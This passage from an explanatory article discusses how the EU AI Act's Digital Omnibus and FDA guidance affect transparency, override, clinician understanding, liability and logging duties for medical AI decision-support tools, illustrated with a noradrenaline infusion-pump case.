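Critics fear that such a move would weaken protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a campaign group's response to a similar proposal during the Omnibus negotiations, argued that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply directly to products in the category that devices would have moved to, and that these exclude the duties of transparency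 and oversight. After the December vote, the German testing association TÜV-Verband also warned of new risks to patients, though its members earn money from testing products.

The duties could survive in the device rules instead. A regulatory specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the Commission's proposal would in effect move the AI requirements there. The Omnibus already requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Which law contains the duties matters little to a nurse or doctor, as long as the final text still requires a system to disclose its limits and allow an override.

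### Disclosure, understanding and responsibility

A manufacturer could follow all these rules without showing that clinicians read or understand what it discloses. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software allows independent review. Such a test could check whether a nurse can find the reason for an alert and explain it in the time a real infusion allows, but the guidance sets no time limit or pass mark.

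Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, and this duty already applies. But the Omnibus softened it, and the European Union now states that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of understanding. A hospital could meet the duty with a general course on AI, without telling staff that its dosing software does not aim for a target blood pressure.

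Device rules also do not settle who is at fault when a patient is harmed. Whether a nurse was negligent to override a correct warning, or a doctor to follow a wrong recommendation, is a separate legal question. The US exemption assumes that the clinician uses independent judgement, so a manufacturer might argue that the clinician should have caught the error. That argument would be unfair if the reason for the recommendation or warning was on a second screen and the patient needed the drug at once.

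Records can help an investigator reconstruct what happened, and Taylor Wessing lists logging among the AI Act's requirements. In the noradrenaline case, a pump's log could show that the warning appeared at 03:12:07 and that the nurse pressed "yes" two seconds later. That would be strong evidence that the nurse did not check the prescription after seeing the warning. If the nurse had taken twenty seconds to respond, the log could not show whether they were reading the warning or attending to the patient.
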